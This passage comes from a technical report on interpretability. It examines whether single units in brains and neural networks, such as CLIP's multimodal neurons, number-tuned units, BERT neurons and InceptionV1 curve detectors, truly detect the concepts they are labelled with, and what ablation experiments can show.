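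The sample is small, though, and moving from one short story to another is a modest change of context. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 units while patients retold the stories, and none of the 22 differed between stories. If 12% of all such cells did differ, a sample of 22 would still include none of them about 6% of the time. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that cells in the same part of the brain do change what they represent between a spatial task and a memory task, so a change of task may matter more than a change of story.

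### What 80 other pictures can rule out

The Aniston cell stayed silent for 80 pictures, but the patient could have recognised many thousands of other things. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), estimated how many of them would also have activated a typical cell. Let a be the fraction of familiar things to which a cell responds. If all values of a are equally likely at the outset and a cell responds to r of S stimuli, the probability density of a becomes

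f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, r) · aʳ(1 − a)^(S−r)

where C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from S. The mean of this distribution is (r + 1)/(S + 2), so for a cell that responds to one of 100 stimuli the best estimate of a is about 2%.

That figure is too high for a typical cell, because most of the recorded cells responded to nothing. Waydo and colleagues extended the method to all the cells in a session, applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions, and got a mean estimate of 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, a typical cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

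Gale and colleagues, among others, have repeated this figure as 50 to 150 other *images*. But Waydo and colleagues counted distinct things, such as a person or a building, each of which can appear in any number of images. Their figure is therefore a bigger problem for the label than 50 to 150 images would be.

It is also consistent with the clean result for Aniston. Suppose a cell responds to 0.54% of all familiar things, and the 80 other pictures all show different ones. The probability that none of them activates the cell is

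(1 − 0.0054)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.65

A cell with dozens of preferred subjects would seem to respond to only one about two times out of three. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had similarly argued that if half an hour was enough to find a picture that drove a cell, the cell probably responded to more than one kind of thing.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that every recorded cell helps to represent familiar things. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive cells, *a* increased to 0.9%. They still regard their estimate as an upper bound, because many cells near an electrode never fire during a recording, and because the patients saw mostly familiar people and places, which probably produce more responses than unfamiliar ones.

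Artificial units can be tested on far more images than biological neurons can. If a unit stays inactive on N randomly chosen images that lack the concept, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/N. This bound is nearly 4% for 80 images and 0.003% for 100,000. It applies only to images like those in the sample, so testing a unit on photographs doesn't establish its false-alarm rate on drawings.

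### Photographs, drawings and names in CLIP

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI looked for similar invariance in CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a unit that responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider". It also responds to pictures of spiders. Like the response to Lisa Kudrow, this suggests that the unit covers a family of associated things and that "Spider-Man" is too narrow a label.

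Units that respond to written words as well as pictures can cause classification errors. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten label reading "iPod" stuck on it. If a unit responds to the word and the object alike, we can't tell from its activation which of them is in the picture. Such a unit would pass an invariance test for "anything to do with iPods" but would not work as a detector of the object itself.

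### Units tuned to number

Number is a harder concept to isolate than a person, because changing the number of dots in a picture always changes something else. If n dots have an average area s, their total area is

A = ns

so A and s cannot both stay the same when n changes. Density causes the same problem. If we measure it as the number of dots divided by H, the area of the region they span, then n/H and H cannot both stay constant. No single set of pictures can break all the links, so several sets have to share the work.

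Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, used three. They had trained a convolutional network to classify objects in photographs, with no training on number, and then showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots:

| Set | Stays constant | Still changes with number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | average dot size | total dot area |
| First control | total dot area and density | average dot size, region spanned |
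| Second control (items of various shapes) | region spanned | density |

A unit that responds to total area would show a tuning curve for number in the standard set, but its response would be flat in the first control set. A unit that responds to density would also have a flat response in the first control set, but its response would vary with number in the second.

The researchers used 336 pictures, 21 for each of 16 numbers, and analysed the activations with a two-way analysis of variance. This test separates the effect of number from the effect of the picture set, and checks whether a unit's tuning to number depends on the set (an interaction). A unit passed if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the set nor the interaction did. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. At most about 1% would be expected to pass by chance.

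Each of these units is a single grid position within a channel, rather than a whole channel. The layer has 768 channels of 49 positions each, so the 3,601 units could come from as few as 74 channels.

The more serious weakness is that a unit passes two parts of the test when the researchers fail to find an effect. With 21 pictures per number spread over three sets, a moderate difference between sets could easily go unnoticed, and using fewer pictures would have made those parts easier to pass. An equivalence test like the one Rey and colleagues used would fix this. Dot pictures are easy to generate, so a researcher could also use thousands, but then nearly every unit would show a tiny but statistically significant effect of the set. The researcher would have to decide beforehand how much variation to tolerate.

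The range of numbers tested also affects which number a unit appears to prefer. Most of the units that passed preferred small numbers, with 1,110 responding most to a single dot. Another 133 preferred 30, while only 19 preferred 22. Since 30 was the largest number shown, a unit that responds more strongly to more dots would also count as preferring 30. Nasr and colleagues found that units whose responses rise or fall steadily with number made up 0.5% of the layer, or about 190. These are too few to explain all 1,243 units that preferred 1 or 30, but showing pictures of 40 or 50 dots would have been a simple further check.

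### Number tuning without training

Surprisingly, later work found that a network doesn't need training to have units tuned to number. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) took a trained AlexNet and randomly shuffled the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer, which destroyed what the filters had learned. They showed the scrambled network 1 to 30 dots, again in three sets of pictures, and still found units tuned to number.

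According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, such tuning could come from adding up units whose activation rises with number and units whose activation falls. A small example shows how. Suppose one unit outputs ln n for n dots and another outputs 30 − n. A third unit multiplies the first output by 4, adds the second and has a bias of −29:

a(n) = ReLU(4 ln n + (30 − n) − 29)

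The unit's activation is 0 for one dot, 1.8 for two, 2.5 for four, 1.3 for eight, and 0 for eleven or more. This tuning curve peaks at four. Replacing the weight of 4 with another number w, and adjusting the bias, moves the peak to w. Random weights will produce some curves like this by chance.

It isn't clear that this happened in the trained network. When Nasr and colleagues silenced the units whose responses steadily rise or fall, the share of tuned units and their average tuning curves barely changed. Units whose responses rise or fall less steadily didn't meet the researchers' definition, so they weren't silenced and may have made up for the loss.

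The scrambled network does not prove the label wrong, because a unit can be tuned to number whether or not training caused the tuning. But people tend to read "number detector" to mean that the network learned to detect number because this was useful, and the tuning alone is no evidence of that. The right baseline is a scrambled copy of the network, because the 1% expected from the statistical test does not measure how often random weights produce tuning.

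Dots may also make the test too easy, because they are already separate from one another and from the background. To count sheep in a photograph, a network has to work out where each sheep ends. In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, a trained AlexNet and an untrained one differed in how groups of units encoded the number of things in real scenes. The paper suggests that training on photographs helps the network separate objects from their surroundings. "Number of dots" is therefore a safer label than "number of items" for a unit that has passed only tests with dots.

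Another criticism is that a network may not need units with a preferred number. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, a review, describes a network trained to reconstruct images rather than classify them. Some of its units' activations changed steadily with number. The review regards this kind of code as the more general mechanism, but accepts that both kinds could exist in different groups of cells.

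### A BERT neuron in three kinds of text

The same problem arises with language models, because each collection of text covers some subjects more than others. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer outputs 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of a neuron. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model, then looked at the ten sentences from each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron.

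Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

The researchers then had people annotate lists of ten sentences for 25 random neurons, without telling them whether a list contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators saw a pattern for 80% of the neurons, but for only 14% of the lists of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. However, the patterns changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

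Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations, the simplest of which is annotator error. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 lists and another found 40 patterns in 25 lists, so some patterns probably depended a good deal on the annotator.

They also blame the collections, which occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The ten strongest sentences therefore come from a different region in each collection, and there is little reason to expect one collection's ten to resemble another's.

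This doesn't explain why each list makes sense on its own. The researchers attribute that to what they call local semantic coherence, which means that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one cluster, so the list has a theme even if the direction has no meaning. Two results fit this explanation. Top sentences were closer to being one another's nearest neighbours when the annotators had seen a pattern in them than when they hadn't. Random directions also produced patterns about as often as neurons did, 82% of the time.

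Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept. A *global* concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction, wherever one starts. A *dataset-level* concept does so only among sentences from one dataset. A *local* concept is a cluster with no direction.

To look for global concepts, they divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the order of the five counts were random, a word would become steadily more or less frequent in 2/5! of cases, or 1.7%. Within a single collection, the actual figure was between 23% and 30% of all pairs of neuron and word. In all four collections at once, it was 1.9%. That sounds negligible, but if the collections had nothing in common the figure would be about

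0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278 ≈ 0.5%

and most of the 1.9% changed in the same direction every time, which would be rarer still. So some neurons do follow something in all four collections. The words that did this most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which nobody would guess from a list of questions about songs.

The result may not apply to every unit in every model. The neurons in this study are the coordinates of a layer's output, where no nonlinearity singles out individual units, which may be why random directions did just as well. The study examined earlier layers only informally.

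Part of the illusion may also come from comparing weak activations with strong ones. The ranges of the top ten activations from two collections overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, even the weakest of one collection's ten sentences activated the neuron more than the strongest of the other's. If the questions about songs activate neuron 221 far more than anything in the novels does, "questions about songs" could be a good label for its strong activations. Pooling the collections and sampling sentences from the same band of activation would settle whether this mismatch contributes to the illusion.

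Still, researchers should test any unit's label on text from several sources, not just resample a single collection as Yan and colleagues did.

### Fixing the word and changing the context

With text, a researcher can also build the controls by hand. A unit that supposedly responds to French might respond to French words or to French passages, which almost always occur together in ordinary text. The word "table" is spelled the same in French and English, so we can compare the unit's activation on "table" in "Elle pose le livre sur la table" and "She puts the book on the table". If the unit activates on the word only in the French sentence, it must be using the context. The reverse test puts a French word, such as "maison", into an English sentence. A unit for French passages should not activate on it.

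In left-to-right models such as GPT-2, a unit's activation on a token depends only on that token and the text before it. A test that changes the context of "table" therefore has to change the text before the word. In BERT, changing the text after the word also works, because activations depend on context in both directions.

The GPT-2 XL neuron labelled "days of the week", described earlier, shows why both tests are necessary. The examples that counted against its label differed in the day, its position and the preceding word, so they cannot show which of the three matters. A proper test of whether the neuron responds to the day or the preposition would cross the two factors, as with the dogs and lawns, by using "on" and another preposition before both a day and a company.

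*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project posted on a forum, compares neurons across prompts on a larger scale. It recorded the activations of all 239,616 neurons in the processing blocks of the language model Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and five related prompts, such as "The capital of Texas is Austin". Most neurons had diffuse activations with several peaks and no obvious meaning. A minority peaked on the same word, or on words with the same function, in every prompt. Some of these looked polysemantic in a single prompt and made sense only when compared across several prompts.

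The project took about 20 hours and used one model and a few families of prompts, so it offers a method more than a finding. Its prompts also share most of their words, which makes them easy to compare but doesn't separate a word from what it refers to. A neuron that peaks on "Texas" in every prompt might respond to the state or just to the word. Telling these apart would require one prompt that refers to the state without naming it, perhaps as "the Lone Star State", and another that uses "Texas" for something else, such as a guitarist's surname.

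## Does the network use the unit as the interpretation says?

A unit could respond to dogs in every setting, and to nothing else, without affecting anything the network does. Later layers receive a unit's activation only through its outgoing weights, so if those are all zero, the activation makes no difference. They don't even have to be zero. An image classifier computes a score zₖ for each category k and converts the scores into probabilities:

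pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose a unit detects dogs perfectly but adds the same amount c to every class score. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by e^c, which cancels, so the network classifies every photograph exactly as it would without the unit.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses. They cite studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require. The same distinction applies to human vision. Researchers can work out an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

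### Choosing a replacement value

To find out whether the network uses a unit, a researcher can ablate it. Besides fixing the activation at zero or at its average, one can resample it, which means replacing it with the activation that the unit had on a randomly chosen input. (In the swaps that Huang and colleagues used to test written explanations, the researchers chose the other input deliberately.)

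These options can give different results. Suppose the unit feeds a later unit through a weight v. Replacing its activation a with c changes the later unit's sum by v(c − a). If a has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared change is

zero: v²(σ² + μ²)
mean: v²σ²
resampling: 2v²σ²

Take a dog unit that outputs 10 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the rest, so that its mean is 1 and its variance is 9. Compare it with a unit that tracks brightness and has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. With v = 1, the average squared changes are:

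| Replacement | Dog unit | Brightness unit | What may be unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 26 | the value is outside the unit's normal range |
| Mean | 9 | 1 | the value is one the unit never produces |
| Resampled | 18 | 2 | the value doesn't fit the rest of the layer |

Setting the brightness unit to zero has a large effect mainly because it lowers the later unit's sum by about 5 on every photograph. In the extreme case, a unit that always outputs 5 carries no information, but setting it to zero could severely damage the network's performance if later units depend on that constant. Mean ablation and resampling would correctly change nothing.

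Mean ablation suits the dog unit less well, because the unit never outputs its mean value of 1. On the nine photographs in ten without a dog, mean ablation adds a weak dog signal. Resampling uses only values that the unit produces, but it will make the dog unit fire at full strength on some photographs of empty beaches, while the units for snouts and fur stay inactive. The result also depends on the random draw, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

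The average is often the safer choice, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the opposite in a network trained on small photographs. As they removed more and more channels, setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. This may be because ReLU units output exactly zero for many inputs, so zero is an ordinary value for them, whereas setting dozens of channels to their averages makes them all slightly active for every image. No single replacement suits every unit, so a result that holds under all three is more convincing than one tested with only one.

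### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the units that interpretability researchers found most appealing were also the most important. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated the selectivity index described earlier, (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), for the class that activated it most on average. They then set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's performance on test images fell.

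A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it did. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising their ideal inputs, might be misleading.

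Pooling the layers could produce a negative correlation by itself, because removing units from early layers did more damage and selectivity was higher in later layers. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and the later layers showed none. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) advises against comparing selectivity across layers. In its experiments, which removed growing numbers of units from one layer at a time, the more selective units generally mattered more.

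Morcos and colleagues also point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A unit that detects fur would respond to many of ImageNet's classes, so it could get a low selectivity score even if "fur" described it perfectly.

### Small overall losses, large losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the result but thought overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied networks that classify objects or scenes, including an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One of its units responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

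Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. Every class had the same number of test images, so the 23 points lost on youth hostels add only 23/365, or about 0.06 points, to the overall drop. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy never fell by more than 1 point.

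However, the largest of 365 drops will look impressive even if removing the unit has no systematic effect. Suppose that removing a unit randomly turned 5% of the answers in each class of 200 test images from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. The worst-hit class would then typically lose between 6 and 7 points. A maximum drop of 10 points is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 23 or 50. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer and found smaller maximum drops than for units. This is a suitable baseline because chance inflates the maximum drop for random directions in the same way.

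They then tested whether what a unit responds to can predict which class suffers most when the unit is removed. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets, using each unit's IoU with every concept from Network Dissection as input. On units from two other AlexNets, it picked the right class out of 365 about 39% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, though a fairer baseline would account for some classes being the worst-hit more often than others. This is better evidence for interpretations than the individual examples, because information about what units respond to predicted the effect of removing them from networks the classifier had not seen.

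Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the argument to small groups of units. They studied a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place and tested how well it separated each class from all the others, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For each class, they used the training images to rank the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class. They then removed the top-ranked units together and measured accuracy on new images, so that the drop they reported did not come from the images used to pick the units.

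The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept the top 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, although the network could then recognise almost nothing else. The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%.

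A network that never answered "ski resort" would also score 50%. Bau and colleagues report that the important units mostly had a positive correlation with their class, so setting them to zero probably lowers the ski resort score on every image. That could produce much of the drop even if images of ski resorts still got higher ski resort scores than images of other scenes. The researchers also chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and then looked up what they responded to, which is the reverse of testing a label. To test the label "snow", they would start with the snow unit and predict which classes the network would recognize less accurately without it.

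Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched their labels better than units important to one class or none. A snow unit, for example, can help the network recognize ski resorts, igloos and glaciers without being specific to any of them. This may partly explain why class selectivity was a poor guide to importance.

### Training networks without selective units

To find out whether networks need selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, carried out the training experiment mentioned earlier. A classifier learns by minimising a loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. They added a second term:

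loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

The researchers averaged selectivity over all units in a layer and then over all layers except the output layer, using the same selectivity index as Morcos and colleagues. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity (α = −1) lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy was only about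 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had made these less selective too, so the selectivity had not just moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum selectivity of combinations hardly changed, so the networks may have kept selective combinations there.

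An index of 0.35 means that a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most is 1.35/0.65, or about 2.1 times its average for the others. At 0.22 the ratio is about 1.6. The typical unit in the ordinary network was therefore far from a detector for a single class, and the penalty made it even less selective. The experiment shows that networks can classify images well without much class selectivity, but not whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has, because the penalised network had learned to manage without them. So Leavitt and Morcos go too far when they suggest in their position paper that examining the class selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function.

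### Selective and highly active units

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suspected that earlier studies had mixed important selective units with unimportant ones. For each class and layer in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, they sorted the units by selectivity and overall average activation into a grid of 16 cells with equal numbers of units. Selectivity here is the difference between a unit's average activation for the class and for other classes. They then set all the units in one cell to zero and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking.

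In all four networks, removing the units that were both the most selective and the most active caused the largest drops in rank. In one layer of AlexNet, removing these units pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. The junco, a small bird, dropped by at most 60 places in any layer. Removing selective but less active units mattered much less, which could explain why selectivity alone had been a weak predictor. In MobileNetV2, however, highly active units were important whether or not they were selective.

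Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each cell to identify the class from the units' activations. Probes worked well on units that strongly preferred other classes, since the inactivity of those units is informative, but removing the units didn't affect the network's ability to recognise the class. The researchers treat this as evidence that a probe can find information the network doesn't use.

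The choice of replacement value probably contributes to both results. Setting a unit to zero changes the next layer's input by v × a, so the change is larger for highly active units. If a unit is nearly silent on photographs of juncos, setting it to zero will barely change anything on them, even if the network relies on that silence. Repeating the experiment with resampled activations would help, because the normally silent units would then sometimes be active on these photographs.

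### Information available elsewhere

A related but different question is whether a network's category-selective units respond like the corresponding regions of the human brain. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained networks, using the same pictures that neuroscientists use to find such regions in the brain. They reliably found such units, but the units' responses to individual photographs differed from those of the corresponding brain regions, whose responses were highly consistent from person to person. For example, face-selective units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces.

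The researchers then removed all the selective units from a layer and used the remaining ones to predict people's brain responses. The predictions were hardly any worse, but predictions from the selective units alone were much worse. So the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting these responses.

Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to how important a unit is for a network's task, but the study's removal experiment didn't measure performance on the task. It also fitted a new prediction model after removing the units, and that model could draw on any other unit that carried similar information. In an ordinary ablation, the later layers keep their old weights. A network may therefore depend on its face units even though other units contain enough information about faces to replace them in a refitted model. Prince, Alvarez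 and Konkle tested recognition in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They found that in networks that had learned from images without labels, removing the units selective for different categories caused separate, specific recognition deficits.

### When ablation changes nothing

Removing a unit may have no effect because another unit does the same job. Suppose two units each output 10 when a dog is present, and the network answers "dog" if their sum is above 5. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 10 and the same answer, so both would look useless if tested one at a time. Removing both lowers the sum to 0 and changes the answer, which shows that the network uses them.

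Hu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on mice. While a mouse prepares to move, the activity of neurons in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. Silencing only one side would have suggested that its uninterrupted activity wasn't needed.

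A network's redundancy also depends on its training. Dropout, a common technique, randomly silences units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand this by copying information into several units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to a convolutional layer, removing single units from that layer did much less damage to individual classes. The layer also had fewer units that matched a concept, so the information had spread out rather than just been duplicated. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the effects of removing units on ten classes varied considerably from one trained network to another, so results from one copy of a network may not carry over to another.

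The network can also compensate for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens, and found that later components made up for part of the loss. This self-repair occurred in several families and sizes of model, and on ordinary text as well as on specially constructed prompts. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

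One mechanism is LayerNorm, which rescales the model's activations to a standard size. Consider a simplified version with only two numbers, where the first supports the right answer and the second is irrelevant. Suppose the model's components add up to (6, 8). This has length √(6² + 8²) = 10, so after rescaling to length 1 the first number is 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (3, 2) leaves (3, 6). If we still divided by 10, the first number would be 0.3, but the new length is about 6.7, so it is 0.45. The rescaling has made up for half the loss. If the head had contributed (3, 6) instead, removing it would leave (3, 2) and the first number would *rise* to 0.83, even though the head had supported the right answer.

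The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified, Anti-Erasure, involves small sets of neurons. They removed whole attention heads, which are much larger than single neurons, but removing a neuron also changes what LayerNorm rescales. To measure a unit's effect without self-repair, a researcher can hold all later components, including the scaling factor, at the values they had before the ablation. The difference between this result and that of an ordinary ablation shows how much the rest of the network compensated.

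### When ablation changes something

A clear drop in performance is easier to interpret, but it only shows that the unit is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from the unit's causal role, which is the operation it performs.

In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, which makes the region look essential for song. But when researchers destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so part of the immediate disruption comes from that disturbance rather than from the loss of the region's normal function.

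A trained network doesn't recover in this way unless someone retrains it, but ablation can disturb its later layers too. Setting the constant unit from earlier to zero could ruin the network's performance on dogs, even though the unit has nothing to do with them. Concluding that the unit represents dogs would be like the error in the microprocessor study, where Donkey Kong needed a transistor that wasn't specific to that game.

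Even without such disturbance, removing units with different roles can cause the same drop in accuracy. The unit described earlier that responds to leashes and lawns gives the network useful evidence about dogs, so removing it would lower accuracy on ordinary dog photographs, just as removing a true dog unit would. Turning up either unit on a photograph of an empty room would make the network more likely to answer "dog", so this test doesn't distinguish them either.

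### Predicting what should change

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then working out where an intervention should have an effect, what should change and how, and what should stay roughly the same. For the dog unit, we could predict what happens to the network's dog score when we set the unit to zero:

| Photograph | If the unit detects dogs | If it detects leashes and lawns |
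|---|---|---|
| Dog with a leash on a lawn | falls | falls |
| Dog on a sofa | falls | no change |
| Leash on an empty lawn | no change | falls |

The last two rows can distinguish between the interpretations, but they test what activates the unit rather than what the network does with it. Setting a silent unit to zero does nothing, so the "no change" entries in these rows follow from the unit being silent.

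To test how the network uses the unit, we have to predict which *outputs* will change when we remove it on inputs where it fires. On the photograph of the dog on the sofa, the scores for dogs should fall, but the score for "sofa" should barely change. If both fall by the same amount, the unit may have a more general role, such as strengthening the response to any object in the foreground. We should also remove other units with similar average activations in the same way. If removing them lowers the dog scores just as much, we would learn little about this particular unit from the result.

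Bau and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a different kind of network, which generates pictures of churches. When they removed 20 units associated with trees, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared. Other objects stayed intact, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. They also did the opposite, activating 20 units associated with doors. Doors appeared in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. These units help produce doors, but their effect depends on the surrounding scene, so "draws a door here" would misdescribe their role.

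## Has any unit passed all the tests?

A family of ten curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 comes closest to passing all the tests. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied these units for months in *Curve Detectors*, though they had expected to spend a week. (Nick Cammarata, the lead author, argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main job.) They chose curves partly because artificial curves are easy to draw, and partly because the units are only a few layers from the pixels, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the input.

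"Curve Detectors" divides the statement "these units detect curves" into four claims. Causality means that the units are activated by curves themselves, not by something that accompanies curves. Generality means that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity means that a unit has no meaningful second function, which is a looser requirement than high purity as defined in this report. The fourth claim is that the units form a family that covers every orientation.

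*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) lists seven arguments for these claims. Four rely on how the units respond to images, and three on the network's weights.

### Responses to images

Feature visualization produces a curve for each of these units every time, even when the procedure rewards variety among the images, so a unit is unlikely to respond about as strongly to any other kind of stimulus. The procedure looks only for strong activations, however, so it could miss stimuli that activate the unit more weakly. Olah and colleagues also treat the images as causal evidence, since everything in them is there because it raised the activation. That is reasonable for synthesised images, but the networks with misleading visualizations described earlier show that responses to photographs need to be tested separately.

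For that test, the researchers studied one unit, 3b:379. They randomly sampled image crops from every part of its range, including those with negative weighted sums, which ReLU sets to zero. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or otherwise flawed. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. If the unit also responded moderately to something unrelated to curves, as in the example of dogs and lorries, this sample should have revealed it.

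Many of the top images show clocks, so 3b:379 could have been a clock detector. To find which part of an image mattered, the researchers calculated how much each earlier unit contributed to the weighted sum, then synthesised an image from these contributions. The synthesised image showed the curves within the photographs. The contributions are only approximate, because an intermediate step with its own ReLU lies between 3b:379 and the previous layer. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this ReLU when they multiplied out the weights.

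For a more systematic test, the researchers drew curves with different combinations of orientation and radius and measured the activation for each. The best drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. They also responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, which makes sense because a tighter curve of the same length contains more orientations. A 60-pixel arc turns through 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only 14 degrees if its radius is 240.

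A unit that responded to any shape at the right orientation might pass this test too, so the researchers also drew angles. Angles activated the units when one side was aligned with the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle was close to that curve. Activation increased as the researchers gradually rounded the corners. This supports the interpretation that the units detect curves rather than any line at this orientation, although straight edges in a narrow range of orientations activate them weakly.

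Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or radius of the drawn curves sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. A description such as "responds to curves at about this angle" doesn't predict these jumps.

In the joint tuning experiment, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit. As the photographs turned, that unit's activation gradually fell and the unit for the next orientation began to fire. If one unit detected clocks and the next detected plates, rotating a photograph of a clock would not make the plate unit fire. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the units respond to rotated versions of the same thing.

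A tuning curve helped correct the label of another unit, in the next layer. The unit seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which made no sense for a curve detector. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Evidence from the weights

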